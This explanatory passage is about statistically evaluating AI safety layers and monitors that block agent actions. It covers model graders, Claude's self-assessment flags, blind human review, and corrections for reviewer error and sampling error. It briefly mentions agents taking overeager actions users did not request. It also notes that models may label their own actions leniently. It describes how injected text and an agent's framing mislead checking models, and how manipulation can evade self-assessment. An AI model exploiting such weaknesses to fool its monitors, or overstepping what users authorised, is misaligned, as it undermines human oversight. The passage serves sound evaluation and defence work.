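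In *Owner-Harm*, a language model with no special training for the task judged whether proposed actions were harmful. It flagged 110 of 176 harmful AgentHarm scenarios and 28 of 176 harmless ones. At the same error rates, it would label more than a third of the correct blocks in an intervention log as mistakes. The same model flagged 16 of 27 AgentDojo attacks when it had a description of the task, but only 1 of 12 in a small pilot where it saw just the tool's name and parameters. An operator that deletes the surrounding text before a model labels the commands may therefore count many correct blocks as mistakes.

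More context can also make the labels worse. When Anthropic gave the auto mode classifier the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls, it performed worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing had more influence on the verdict when the record was longer. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A model that labels a log would probably make similar mistakes. It may label correct blocks as mistakes if it is given the agent's justifications, which lowers measured precision, and it may label blocks on authorised actions as correct if it isn't given the user's request, which raises measured precision.

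A model grader also needs precise criteria. Anthropic had a model grade sessions flagged by its safety pipeline on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how serious the harm was, from overwriting a temporary file to leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Using separate scales keeps the grader from treating every destructive command as a violation. By these labels, 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the grader's input revealed which mode a session had used, which may have influenced the comparison if it did.

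#### Claude's self-assessment

Anthropic also has Claude label its own conversations. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system called self-assessment, which has been running since June 2026 on a large part of Claude's traffic. Immediately after responding, Claude writes a short assessment of the conversation, which can include the reason for a flag, the type of possible harm, its priority, and whether Claude refused the request. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it doesn't block anything, but it can lead to further investigation.

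On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78 percent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags. The share is 94 percent for high-priority conversations, and the reported false-positive rate is 1 percent.

The 78 and 94 percent measure agreement with another model, the expensive classifier, rather than recall. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the classifier flags 600 of them along with 400 harmless ones. At 78 percent agreement, self-assessment flags 780 of those 1,000 flagged conversations. The 780 could include all 600 of the harmful ones or as few as 380. Self-assessment might also flag all, some or none of the 400 harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Its recall could therefore be anywhere between 38 and 100 percent.

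The precision implied by the 1 percent false-positive rate depends on how the rate is defined and how many conversations the expensive classifier flags. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 out of a million conversations, and self-assessment flags 780 of those and 1 percent of the rest, or 9,990. The classifier then supports 7 percent of self-assessment's flags. If the classifier flags 10,000 conversations, the share is 44 percent. If "false-positive rate" instead means the share of flags that were wrong, 99 percent of them were right. A system for selecting conversations for later review can still be useful at 7 percent, because a stronger model or a person will look at the flagged ones before anyone acts.

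Self-assessment has a particular weakness because the same model produces the answer and the label. If Claude mistakes a harmful request for a legitimate one and answers it, it may well make the same mistake when it assesses the conversation. A user who has manipulated Claude into answering may also have manipulated the assessment. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get around its safeguards.

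*Owner-Harm* suggests how seriously injected text can mislead a model that checks an agent's actions. It tests Nous on 60 hijacking attacks, in which someone gains control of an agent, for instance with instructions hidden in a file. The part of Nous that decides before an action runs, which relies partly on a language model, caught 26 of them. Fixed rules that examine files and sequences of tool calls caught another 30. The paper attributes the first check's failure to catch those 30 to injected text that manipulated the model. The exact numbers deserve caution because the benchmark is the author's own, but they show why a labeller shouldn't rely only on text that an attacker could have written.

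A model may also label its own actions more leniently than those of other models. To test for this, an operator can have two models label a mixed set of actions by both, with the models' names removed, and compare their labels with blind human labels. If each model misses a larger share of its own violations than of the other's, the operator should not use either one to label its own actions.

Using the same model in several roles makes such errors harder to notice. Jia and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to expand the scenarios, build the tools, play the simulated user and judge the runs. In a later test with longer conversations, GPT-5.4 was also one of the five agents it judged. Jia and colleagues compared its main judgements with those of three other models, and most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85 percent of runs. This is higher than the agreement between the two human annotators, but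 models can agree because they make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the annotators on 19 of the 128 runs to which both had given the same label.

Anthropic has also used Claude to check claims about Claude. The Next Web reports that the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of the August risk report misrepresented or left out anything. The review took 24 minutes and opened by disclosing that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment, which helps readers interpret the review but doesn't make the reviewer independent.

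### How to run a blind review

A blind review prevents the layer's verdict from influencing the label. For the review to be blind, the operator needs to hide the verdicts and mix in cases that the layer allowed. If every case comes from the intervention log, reviewers will know that the layer blocked all of them.

The allowed cases should resemble the blocked ones. If the blocked cases are database deletions and the allowed ones are requests to list files, reviewers can guess which ones the layer blocked. A better comparison would be deletions that the layer allowed, or actions that scored just below the threshold. Because the operator selects these cases for their similarity, the share of harmful ones among them doesn't represent the share in all allowed traffic.

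Each record shown to reviewers should end with the proposed action, before the layer responds. In Claude Code, for example, a denial with the classifier's reason follows a blocked action, which would reveal the verdict. The operator should also hide the score and any flags from other models. In a system like self-assessment, the operator would also have to hide the stated reason and priority. Reviewers still need the user's messages, the relevant permissions and the rules in force at the time, because they can't judge authorisation from the command alone.

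The operator should settle as many factual questions as possible before the review begins. In the Nous trial, the organisation could have listed every address inside its trust boundary before anyone looked at the flags. The reviewer could then have settled most of the disputed calls by looking up an address, and knowing the verdict would have mattered much less.

Two reviewers should label each case independently, without seeing the layer's verdict. An adjudicator, who also hasn't seen the verdict and preferably doesn't work on the layer, then settles their disagreements. This can't correct a mistake that both reviewers make, so the adjudicator should also check a random sample of the cases on which they agree.

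Suppose an operator reviews 300 blocked and 300 allowed cases in this way. Both reviewers find the block justified in 246 of the blocked cases and unjustified in 24, and they disagree on the other 30. The adjudicator finds the block justified in 18 of those 30.

| How the operator counts the 30 disagreements | Justified blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All unjustified | 246 of 300 | 82 percent |
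| As the adjudicator decides | 264 of 300 | 88 percent |
| All justified | 276 of 300 | 92 percent |

The operator should publish all three figures, or at least the number of disagreements, so readers can see how much the result depended on one person. In this example, even the most generous count is below 96 percent.

The allowed cases also help check the reviewers. Suppose the reviewers call 88 percent of the blocked actions harmful. If they call 5 percent of similar allowed actions harmful, their labels agree fairly well with the layer's decisions. If they call 85 percent of the allowed actions harmful, the layer may be missing many harmful actions, or the reviewers may be calling almost everything harmful. In either case, the 88 percent would be poor evidence that the layer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

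An operator can also measure how much seeing the layer's verdict affects reviewers by randomly dividing them into two groups, giving both the same cases and showing the verdict to only one group. If that group confirms 96 percent of the blocks and the blind group confirms 88 percent, seeing the verdict accounts for about 8 points, apart from chance differences between the groups. Afterward, the operator can ask the blind reviewers to guess what the layer did. If they guess right much more often than chance, they either found clues in the records or could tell from the actions themselves.

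An operator can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting some actions known to be dangerous and some known to be harmless, then counting how many of each the reviewers get right. Planted commands served a similar purpose in Anthropic's study, where the hired testers missed more as their sessions went on, so the operator should spread the planted cases through the whole queue. Short sessions and a random order also help. The operator must remove the planted cases before calculating precision, because it chose how many to include.

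Blind review costs more than having a developer read the log, and it's too slow for incident response, where investigators need the layer's verdict and reasons immediately. An operator can keep its ordinary process for daily work and use blind review only for the sample used to calculate a published figure.

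## Correcting a reported rate for labelling errors

Even blind reviewers mislabel some blocks. An operator that knows how often they do so can correct the precision figure without finding out which labels are wrong. The method comes from medicine, where screening tests miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. In an intervention log, the reviewer is the test and a correct block is the condition to detect.

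### The reviewer-error formula

Let *P* be the layer's true precision, *s* the chance that a reviewer confirms a correct block, and *c* the chance that a reviewer rejects a mistaken one. Statisticians call *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Reviewers confirm a share *s* of the correct blocks and a share 1 − *c* of the mistaken ones, so

reported precision = *sP* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *P*)

Solving for *P* gives

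*P* = (reported precision + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The table applies it to a reported precision of 96 percent when reviewers confirm 99 percent of correct blocks.

| Share of mistaken blocks that reviewers reject (*c*) | True precision | 1 / (*s* + *c* − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 96.6 percent | 1.1 |
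| 50 percent | 93.9 percent | 2.0 |
| 20 percent | 84.2 percent | 5.3 |
| 5 percent | 25.0 percent | 25 |

If reviewers reject only a fifth of the mistaken blocks, 842 of every 1,000 blocks are correct and 158 are mistakes. The reviewers confirm 834 of the correct blocks and 126 of the mistakes, 960 in total.

Some combinations of *s* and *c* are impossible for a given reported precision, because it is a weighted average of *s* and 1 − *c* and must lie between them, apart from sampling error. If reviewers judge 89 percent of all cases correctly, for example, a reported precision of 96 percent would give a true precision of 109 percent. Such a result can mean that the assumed error rates are wrong or don't apply to the data, according to *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026).

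### How the correction magnifies sampling error

The table's last column shows how much the correction multiplies sampling error in the reported figure. If the 96 percent comes from a random sample of 1,000 blocks, its 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.2 points either way. For reviewers who reject a fifth of the mistaken blocks, the interval around the corrected figure of 84.2 percent extends 6.4 points either way.

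This assumes that the operator knows *s* and *c* exactly. In practice it estimates them from trusted cases, whose labels it is willing to treat as ground truth. Let *R* be the reported precision, *n* the number of blocks behind it, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ the numbers of correct and mistaken blocks among the trusted cases. The standard error of the corrected figure is then

√[ *R*(1 − *R*)/*n* + *P*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *P*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)

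With 100 trusted cases of each kind, the margin grows from 6.4 to 12.6 points, so the interval runs from about 72 to 97 percent. This interval is approximate because the formula relies on a normal approximation and the reviewers made only one mistake on the 100 correct blocks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an interval that adds a few imaginary cases to each count, which works better in small samples. For the same data, that interval runs from about 73 to 100 percent and still includes the original 96.

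The correction can also make an estimate worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 result that the corrected figure can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. This happens in the example if reviewers reject half of the mistaken blocks and the correction uses 100 trusted cases of each kind. The raw figure is then about 2 points too high, and its typical error, including sampling error, is 2.2 points. The corrected figure is right on average, but its typical error is 2.4 points.

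### Measuring the reviewers

An operator can measure *s* and *c* by having experts adjudicate a random subset of the blocks that ordinary reviewers have labelled. But when precision is high, the subset contains few mistaken blocks. At a precision of 94 percent, 300 adjudicated blocks include about 18 mistakes, and an estimate of *c* near 50 percent would have a margin of error of roughly 23 percentage points.

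Edwards and colleagues encounter the same difficulty with an HIV survey. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive on a rapid test. An earlier validation study had compared the test with a laboratory standard, and correcting for the error rates it found reduces the estimate to 2.4 percent. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 uninfected people.

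Planted cases avoid this shortage because the operator can add as many known mistakes to the review queue as it likes. But they tend to be easy, since the operator has to be sure of the answer. Suppose reviewers reject 90 percent of the planted mistakes, which are commands such as listing a folder, but only 20 percent of the layer's real mistakes. Using the planted cases, the operator would correct the reported 96 percent to 96.6 percent, when the true figure is 84.2 percent.

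Reviewers' error rates can also change with the material they review. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade exam answers by two other AI models. On biology questions, its *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. A correction that used the same error rates for both sets of answers could rank the worse model above the better one with high statistical confidence. An operator takes a similar risk if it measures its reviewers' error rates on blocks by version 11 of a layer and applies them to version 12, particularly if the update removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones.

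### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

If several reviewers label the same blocks, an operator can try to infer their error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for this while studying errors in patient records. For two categories, the model contains the unknown share of correct blocks and an *s* and a *c* for each reviewer. The calculation alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the reviewers:

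1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each block.
2. Compare each reviewer's labels with these answers to estimate that reviewer's *s* and *c*.
3. Use those estimates, and the estimated share of correct blocks, to calculate the probability that each block was correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the provisional answers, until the numbers stop changing.

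Suppose reviewers A, B and C each label the same 1,250 blocks. The table's last column gives the final calculated probabilities.

| Who confirmed the block | Blocks | Estimated chance that it was correct |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 735 | 99 percent |
| A and B | 85 | 95 percent |
| A and C | 105 | 77 percent |
| B and C | 105 | 77 percent |
| A only | 25 | 36 percent |
| B only | 25 | 36 percent |
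| C only | 105 | 9 percent |
| Nobody | 65 | 2 percent |

By majority vote, 1,030 blocks are correct and 220 are mistakes. Against these labels, A and B each reject 89 percent of the mistakes but C rejects only 52 percent, so C's confirmations get less weight in the next round. The estimated rejection rates settle at 80 percent for A and B and 40 percent for C, and all three reviewers are estimated to confirm 90 percent of the correct blocks. Estimated precision is 80 percent, compared with 82.4 percent by majority vote and 84 percent using C's labels alone.

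Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) note that this calculation often gives implausible error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 (*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*). They prefer a Bayesian version, which avoids these extremes by starting from a weak assumption that reviewers are better than chance.

With only two reviewers, the votes on one set of blocks give three independent counts, too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are two error rates for each reviewer and the prevalence of the condition being labelled. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) solves this by adding a second group with a different prevalence. The two groups give six counts, and if each reviewer's error rates are the same in both, the second prevalence is the only new unknown, making six in total.

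Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The tests disagreed on 13 of 555 people in a school district and 68 of 1,322 in a study at a sanatorium. Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7 percent of the first group and 71.7 percent of the second had tuberculosis, so most disagreements were false positives in the school district and missed cases in the sanatorium. They also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 percent of cases and the Tine test 3.1 percent. These estimates were close to the 3.0 and 3.3 percent that the tests had missed among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed.

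The equations have a second solution, in which everyone's disease status is reversed and both tests are worse than chance. The analyst has to rule it out by assuming that at least one test is better than chance.

An operator could use this method on an intervention log by having a person and a model label blocks from two versions of the layer that differ in precision. The operator would have to assume that each labeller's error rates are the same for both versions, which Fiedler's results make doubtful.

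### When reviewers share their mistakes

Both methods assume that reviewers err independently given the truth. If a block was a mistake, learning that one reviewer confirmed it should not raise the probability that another did. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, although both tests in their own example are skin tests.

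A mistake that all the reviewers share may not show up in their votes. Suppose A, B and C all wrongly believe that a business partner's email address is outside the owner's trust boundary, and 100 of the 1,250 blocks stopped messages to that address. The reviewers vote on those 100 mistaken blocks just as they would on correct ones, so the table of votes doesn't change. The model still estimates a precision of 80 percent, but true precision is 72 percent. Adding reviewers with the same belief would only make the operator more confident in the wrong figure.

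Hard cases also cause shared errors, even when reviewers have no false belief in common, because every reviewer is more likely to get them wrong. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid and Skene's model to include each case's difficulty. This accounts for some of the shared errors, but it can't show that reviewers all hold the same false belief.

Language models used as reviewers often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time.

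Kohli summarises the loss with the effective number of independent judges. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, then

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For the nine models, *r* is 0.39, so together they are about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. However many judges an operator adds, the effective number stays below 1 / *r*, or about 2.6. Kohli also tested Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy. Neither method closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. However, the effective number was also about two in a test where models chose the better of two answers.

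Stronger models from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from a general benchmark. Each model was right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote of the three was right 68 percent of the time, slightly less than the average for a single model. Adding weaker open models raised the effective number of judges because those models made different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples.

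### Prediction-powered inference

Trusted labels are expensive, and model labels are cheap but biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine them by using the trusted labels to measure the model's average error and subtracting it. For a mean, such as precision, the estimate is

average model label on the large set − average of (model label − trusted label) on the small set

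Each label is 1 for a correct block and 0 for a mistaken one. The subtracted average is called the rectifier.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 blocks and confirms 96 percent of them. The operator then draws another 400 blocks at random from the same log, and both the model and an expert panel label them.

| | Experts confirm | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confirms | 346 | 34 | 380 |
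| Model rejects | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

The model confirms 95 percent of these 400 blocks and the experts confirm 87 percent, so the rectifier is 8 points and the corrected precision is 88 percent. If *N* is the size of the large set and *n* the size of the small one, the 95 percent interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √( variance of (model label − trusted label) / *n* + variance of model labels / *N* )

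The margin here is 2.9 points. The 400 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 87 percent with a margin of 3.3 points, and the operator would need about 530 expert labels to reach 2.9. Adding the 10,000 model labels therefore narrows the margin as much as adding about 130 expert labels would.

The saving is this small because the model confirmed 34 of the 52 mistaken blocks. Even good models may not save much when precision is high, because expert labels alone then give a fairly narrow interval. Lee and colleagues work out when applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to unlimited model labels gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels to measure the rate directly. By their formula, if true precision is 96 percent and the model is equally accurate on correct and mistaken blocks, the model has to be right about 97 percent of the time for the correction to help.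 None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. Kohli cites a 2025 proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

A newer version of the method multiplies the model labels by a weight, λ, in both averages. Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate, and setting λ = 0 uses only the trusted labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable choice of λ its variance is no greater than that of an estimate from the trusted labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies this version to automatic scores for AI output.

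#### Choosing between the two corrections

The Rogan-Gladen formula needs more trusted data to reach the same margin of error. On the 10,000 and 400 blocks above, it gives 89.9 percent with a margin of about 4.5 points, wider than the experts' labels alone would give. Fiedler also found the weighted version of prediction-powered inference more stable when judges were inaccurate.

Prediction-powered inference in its basic form requires the trusted cases to come from the same mix as the rest of the log. Suppose true precision in the log is 88 percent, but an operator uses a trusted set with extra doubtful blocks, of which only 70 percent are correct. If the model confirms 99 percent of correct blocks and 65 percent of mistaken ones in both the log and the trusted set, the rectifier is 19 points instead of the 7 that a representative set would give, and the corrected precision is 76 percent.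 The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 88 percent, because it uses the trusted set only to estimate *s* and *c*. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations that varied the share of correct answers in the trusted set.

Their result depends on *s* and *c* staying the same, but doubtful blocks are harder to label, so the model's error rates on them may not apply to the rest of the log. An operator that can draw a fresh random sample from the log should therefore use prediction-powered inference. If it has only an older trusted set with a different mix, the Rogan-Gladen formula is the better choice, provided the cases in that set are about as hard to label as those in the log.

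### Errors that remain after correction

All these corrections rely on treating some set of labels, or some assumption about the reviewers, as true. If the expert panel shares the model's bias, comparing their labels can't reveal it. Suppose 20 of the 346 blocks that both the model and the experts confirmed were really mistakes. True precision would then be around 83 percent rather than 88, but the calculation would give the same estimate and the same margin of 2.9 points, which covers only sampling error.

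A correction also cannot settle what counts as harm. As with the security alerts that Fishbein reviewed, the true precision depends on the definition, and so do a reviewer's *s* and *c*. If an expert panel applies a broader definition than the reviewer did, it will count some of the reviewer's labels as errors even if neither made a mistake. The operator has to choose the definition before the experts label anything. If the choice is disputed, the operator can have the experts label the sample under both definitions and publish two figures.

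## How many labelled interventions a figure like 96 percent needs

Even if every label is correct, a precision figure from a sample of interventions will differ from the layer's true precision by chance, which is called sampling error. Suppose a layer is right in 90 percent of its blocks and reviewers label 25 of them. About 27 percent of the time, they will find at least 24 correct, and the operator could report a precision of 96 percent or more.

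### The Wilson interval

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples. Let *P* be the true precision, *R* the precision in the sample and *n* the number of labelled interventions. Across repeated samples, *R* has a standard deviation of √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*). The Wilson interval contains every value of *P* that is no more than 1.96 of these standard deviations away from *R*. Solving for the two end points gives

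[ *R* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√( *R*(1 − *R*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 96 correct blocks out of 100, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is 90.2 percent. If the true precision were 90.2 percent, the precision measured in samples of 100 would have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and the observed 96 percent would be 5.8 points, or 1.96 standard deviations, above the true value.

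| Correct blocks | Observed precision | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 25 | 96 percent | 80.5 to 99.3 percent |
| 48 of 50 | 96 percent | 86.5 to 98.9 percent |
| 96 of 100 | 96 percent | 90.2 to 98.4 percent |
| 480 of 500 | 96 percent | 93.9 to 97.4 percent |
| 960 of 1,000 | 96 percent | 94.6 to 97.0 percent |

The intervals extend further down than up because precision can't exceed 100 percent. They assume that the labelled blocks are a random sample of independent cases. An operator that labels every block in its June log has no sampling error for June itself. But readers usually want to know how the layer performs on traffic like June's, and the full log is only a sample of that traffic.

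### Why the simple interval fails near 100 percent

The interval in most textbooks is *R* ± 1.96√(*R*(1 − *R*)/*n*). It calculates the standard deviation from the observed precision instead of the true one, which works badly when mistakes are rare. For 24 of 25 correct blocks, the interval runs from 88.3 to 103.7 percent. For 25 of 25 it has no width, even though 25 correct blocks can't prove that the layer never makes a mistake.

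The bootstrap, another common method, has the same problem. It draws many new samples from the original one and uses the spread of their results as the interval, but if the original sample contains no mistakes, the new ones won't either. *BioFirewall* (2026) tests language models as biosecurity screeners, using stand-ins for toxins and for harmless material. Three of the models flagged none of the harmless cases they assessed (63, 82 and 100 cases), and the paper reports a false-positive rate of 0.000 for each, with a bootstrap interval from 0.000 to 0.000. Samples of those sizes can't rule out rates of 3 to 5 percent.

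The simple interval can also fail in large samples, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. For a true rate of 0.5 percent, such as the share of mistaken blocks at a precision of 99.5 percent, they calculate that the interval covers the true rate in 94.5 percent of samples of 591 cases, but in only 79.2 percent of samples of 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one mistake, about 15 percent of the total. The interval from such a sample just reaches 0.5 percent with 591 cases and just misses it with 592.

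*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of AI tests with 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the simple 95 percent interval covered the true score 92.5 percent of the time, averaged over true scores from 0 to 100 percent. Coverage is lower when the true score is near 0 or 100 percent. For a true precision of 96 percent and 100 labelled blocks, the simple interval covers the true value in about 91 percent of samples and the Wilson interval in about 94 percent.

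For 96 correct blocks out of 100, the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for precision runs from 90.1 to 98.9 percent. The lower end is the precision at which 96 or more correct blocks would have a 2.5 percent chance, and the upper end is the precision at which 96 or fewer would. The method guarantees at least 95 percent coverage whatever the true precision is. People call it "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation.

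Brown and colleagues call this interval "wastefully conservative", since its coverage is often well above 95 percent, and recommend Wilson or a similar method for most purposes, except where coverage must never fall below the stated level. A contract or regulation might require that guarantee, which matters most when a layer makes almost no mistakes. At a true precision of about 99.8 percent, the Wilson interval from 100 blocks covers the true value in only about 84 percent of samples.

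### Sample sizes for different claims

The number of labels an operator needs depends on what it wants to claim. The table assumes a true precision of 96 percent.

| Purpose | Independent labelled blocks |
|---|---|
| Estimate precision to within 2 points | About 370 |
| Estimate precision to within 1 point | About 1,500 |
| Show that precision exceeds 90 percent | About 120 |
| Show that precision exceeds 95 percent | About 2,700 |
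| Show that precision has improved from an older version's 94 percent | About 1,900 from each version |

The first two rows come from *n* = 1.96² × *P*(1 − *P*) / margin², so halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The next two use a test that a layer exactly at the threshold *P*₀ would pass 5 percent of the time and a layer with precision *P* would pass 80 percent of the time:

*n* = [ ( 1.645√(*P*₀(1 − *P*₀)) + 0.842√(*P*(1 − *P*)) ) / (*P* − *P*₀) ]²

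The last row uses the equivalent formula for comparing two samples, with a two-sided 5 percent test.

Reviewers can show that precision exceeds 90 percent by labelling 120 blocks and finding no more than 6 mistakes. A layer with a true precision of 90 percent would do that well only about 4 percent of the time. Showing that a layer with 96 percent precision exceeds 95 percent takes over 20 times as many labels because the two figures are so close. Among 2,700 blocks, a layer with 95 percent precision makes 135 mistakes on average and one with 96 percent makes 108, while chance typically moves either count by 10 or 11. Even 960 correct blocks out of 1,000 would not be enough to show that precision exceeds 95 percent.

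An operator may have to wait a long time for this many blocks. The layer in the earlier 100,000-action example blocked 250 actions, so it would have to check about 150,000 actions to produce 370 blocks and more than a million to produce 2,700. More labels also reduce only sampling error and don't correct reviewers' mistakes.

### Intervals around published figures

Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate for auto mode comes from 52 overeager actions. If the classifier missed 9 of them, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent, so its recall on such actions could be from 70 to 91 percent. Anthropic says it will keep expanding this test set, which would need about 220 actions to reduce the margin of error to 5 points.

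Anthropic gives the first stage's miss rate on the same 52 actions as 6.6 percent, which doesn't match a whole number of misses, since 3 would be 5.8 percent and 4 would be 7.7 percent. The post doesn't explain this. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, in which case the 17 percent might not represent exactly 9 misses either.

The interval for auto mode's miss rate in the independent stress test is 74 to 87 percent, so sampling error can't explain why that rate is much higher.

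The false-positive rate of 0.4 percent comes from 10,000 tool calls, of which only about 40 were wrongly blocked. Its interval is 0.29 to 0.54 percent, so the true rate could be a quarter lower or a third higher than reported. The interval is this wide despite the large number of calls because the relative uncertainty of a very low rate depends mainly on how many errors the testers saw. This uncertainty affects precision more than the uncertainty about recall does. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, precision is 17 percent at the reported rates. It ranges from 15 to 18 percent across the interval for recall, and from 13 to 22 percent across the interval for the false-positive rate.

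#### Zero errors and the rule of three

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, presents a safety layer that checks an agent's actions with fixed rules, classifiers and a language model. In its default setting, the layer blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9 percent). It blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, such as installing software packages or sending email, so Fokou reports a false-positive rate of 0 percent.

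To find out which rates are compatible with that result, let *f* be the true false-positive rate. The chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent harmless actions is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. For 50 actions it gives 6 percent, and the exact limit is 5.8 percent. Both are one-sided limits, so they are slightly lower than the two-sided Wilson interval's upper limit of 7.1 percent.

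If 1 action in 1,000 were an attack and the layer blocked 98.9 percent of attacks, a false-positive rate of 6 percent would lower its precision to about 2 percent, from 100 percent with no false positives. To show that the rate is below the 0.4 percent Anthropic reports for auto mode, Fokou would need about 750 legitimate actions with none blocked. Auto mode would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0035 percent to reach 96 percent precision at the same attack frequency, and showing a rate that low would take about 86,000 legitimate actions with none blocked.

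Another result in the paper casts doubt on the zero false-positive rate. In a stricter setting, the layer blocked 18 of the 50 actions, or 36 percent (24 to 50 percent with sampling error). Fourteen of the blocks came from a classifier that the default setting skips for some kinds of action. The other four came from the language model, on commands that both settings process the same way. Fokou attributes these four to variation in the model's answers between runs and says they may or may not recur. If they had occurred in the default run, its false-positive rate would have been 8 percent.

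*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) reports rates of 100 percent from even smaller samples. Its safety layer denied 3 of 3 actions that lacked permission and held 6 of 6 actions that needed confirmation. The Wilson intervals for these rates start at 44 and 61 percent, and the Clopper-Pearson intervals at 29 and 54 percent. The paper calls the permission result an "architectural invariant" instead of a statistical estimate, because the code always filters out actions the user isn't allowed to take. That argument is reasonable for a fixed rule, but it rests on the code, and the three cases only check that the code runs as intended. It doesn't cover parts of the layer that depend on a model's judgement, such as escalating ambiguous requests. The layer escalated 3 of 4 of these in the same tests, which gives a Wilson interval of 30 to 95 percent.

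Sometimes the size of the labelled sample is missing. *Owner-Harm*, for example, counts 157 extra flags as true positives without giving the number checked. If the author read a random 30 and confirmed them all, as many as 13 of the 157 could still be mistakes, and the share of correct flags could be 89 percent instead of 97.5.

### Related cases

All these calculations treat the labelled cases as independent, but blocks from the same session or attack often share a cause, so reviewers tend to give them the same label. If the cases come in groups of size *m*, and *k* is the correlation between labels within a group, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

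design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*k*

The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. For 500 blocks in groups of 5, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the design effect is 3, so the blocks count as about 167 independent ones. If 96 percent of them are correct, the interval widens from 93.9–97.4 to 91.8–98.1 percent. The same calculation gave an effective sample size of about two for Kohli's nine language-model judges.

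A random sample of individual log entries is valid even if some entries are related, as long as the operator only wants to estimate precision for that log. The design effect matters when the operator samples whole sessions or uses the log to predict how the layer will perform in new situations.

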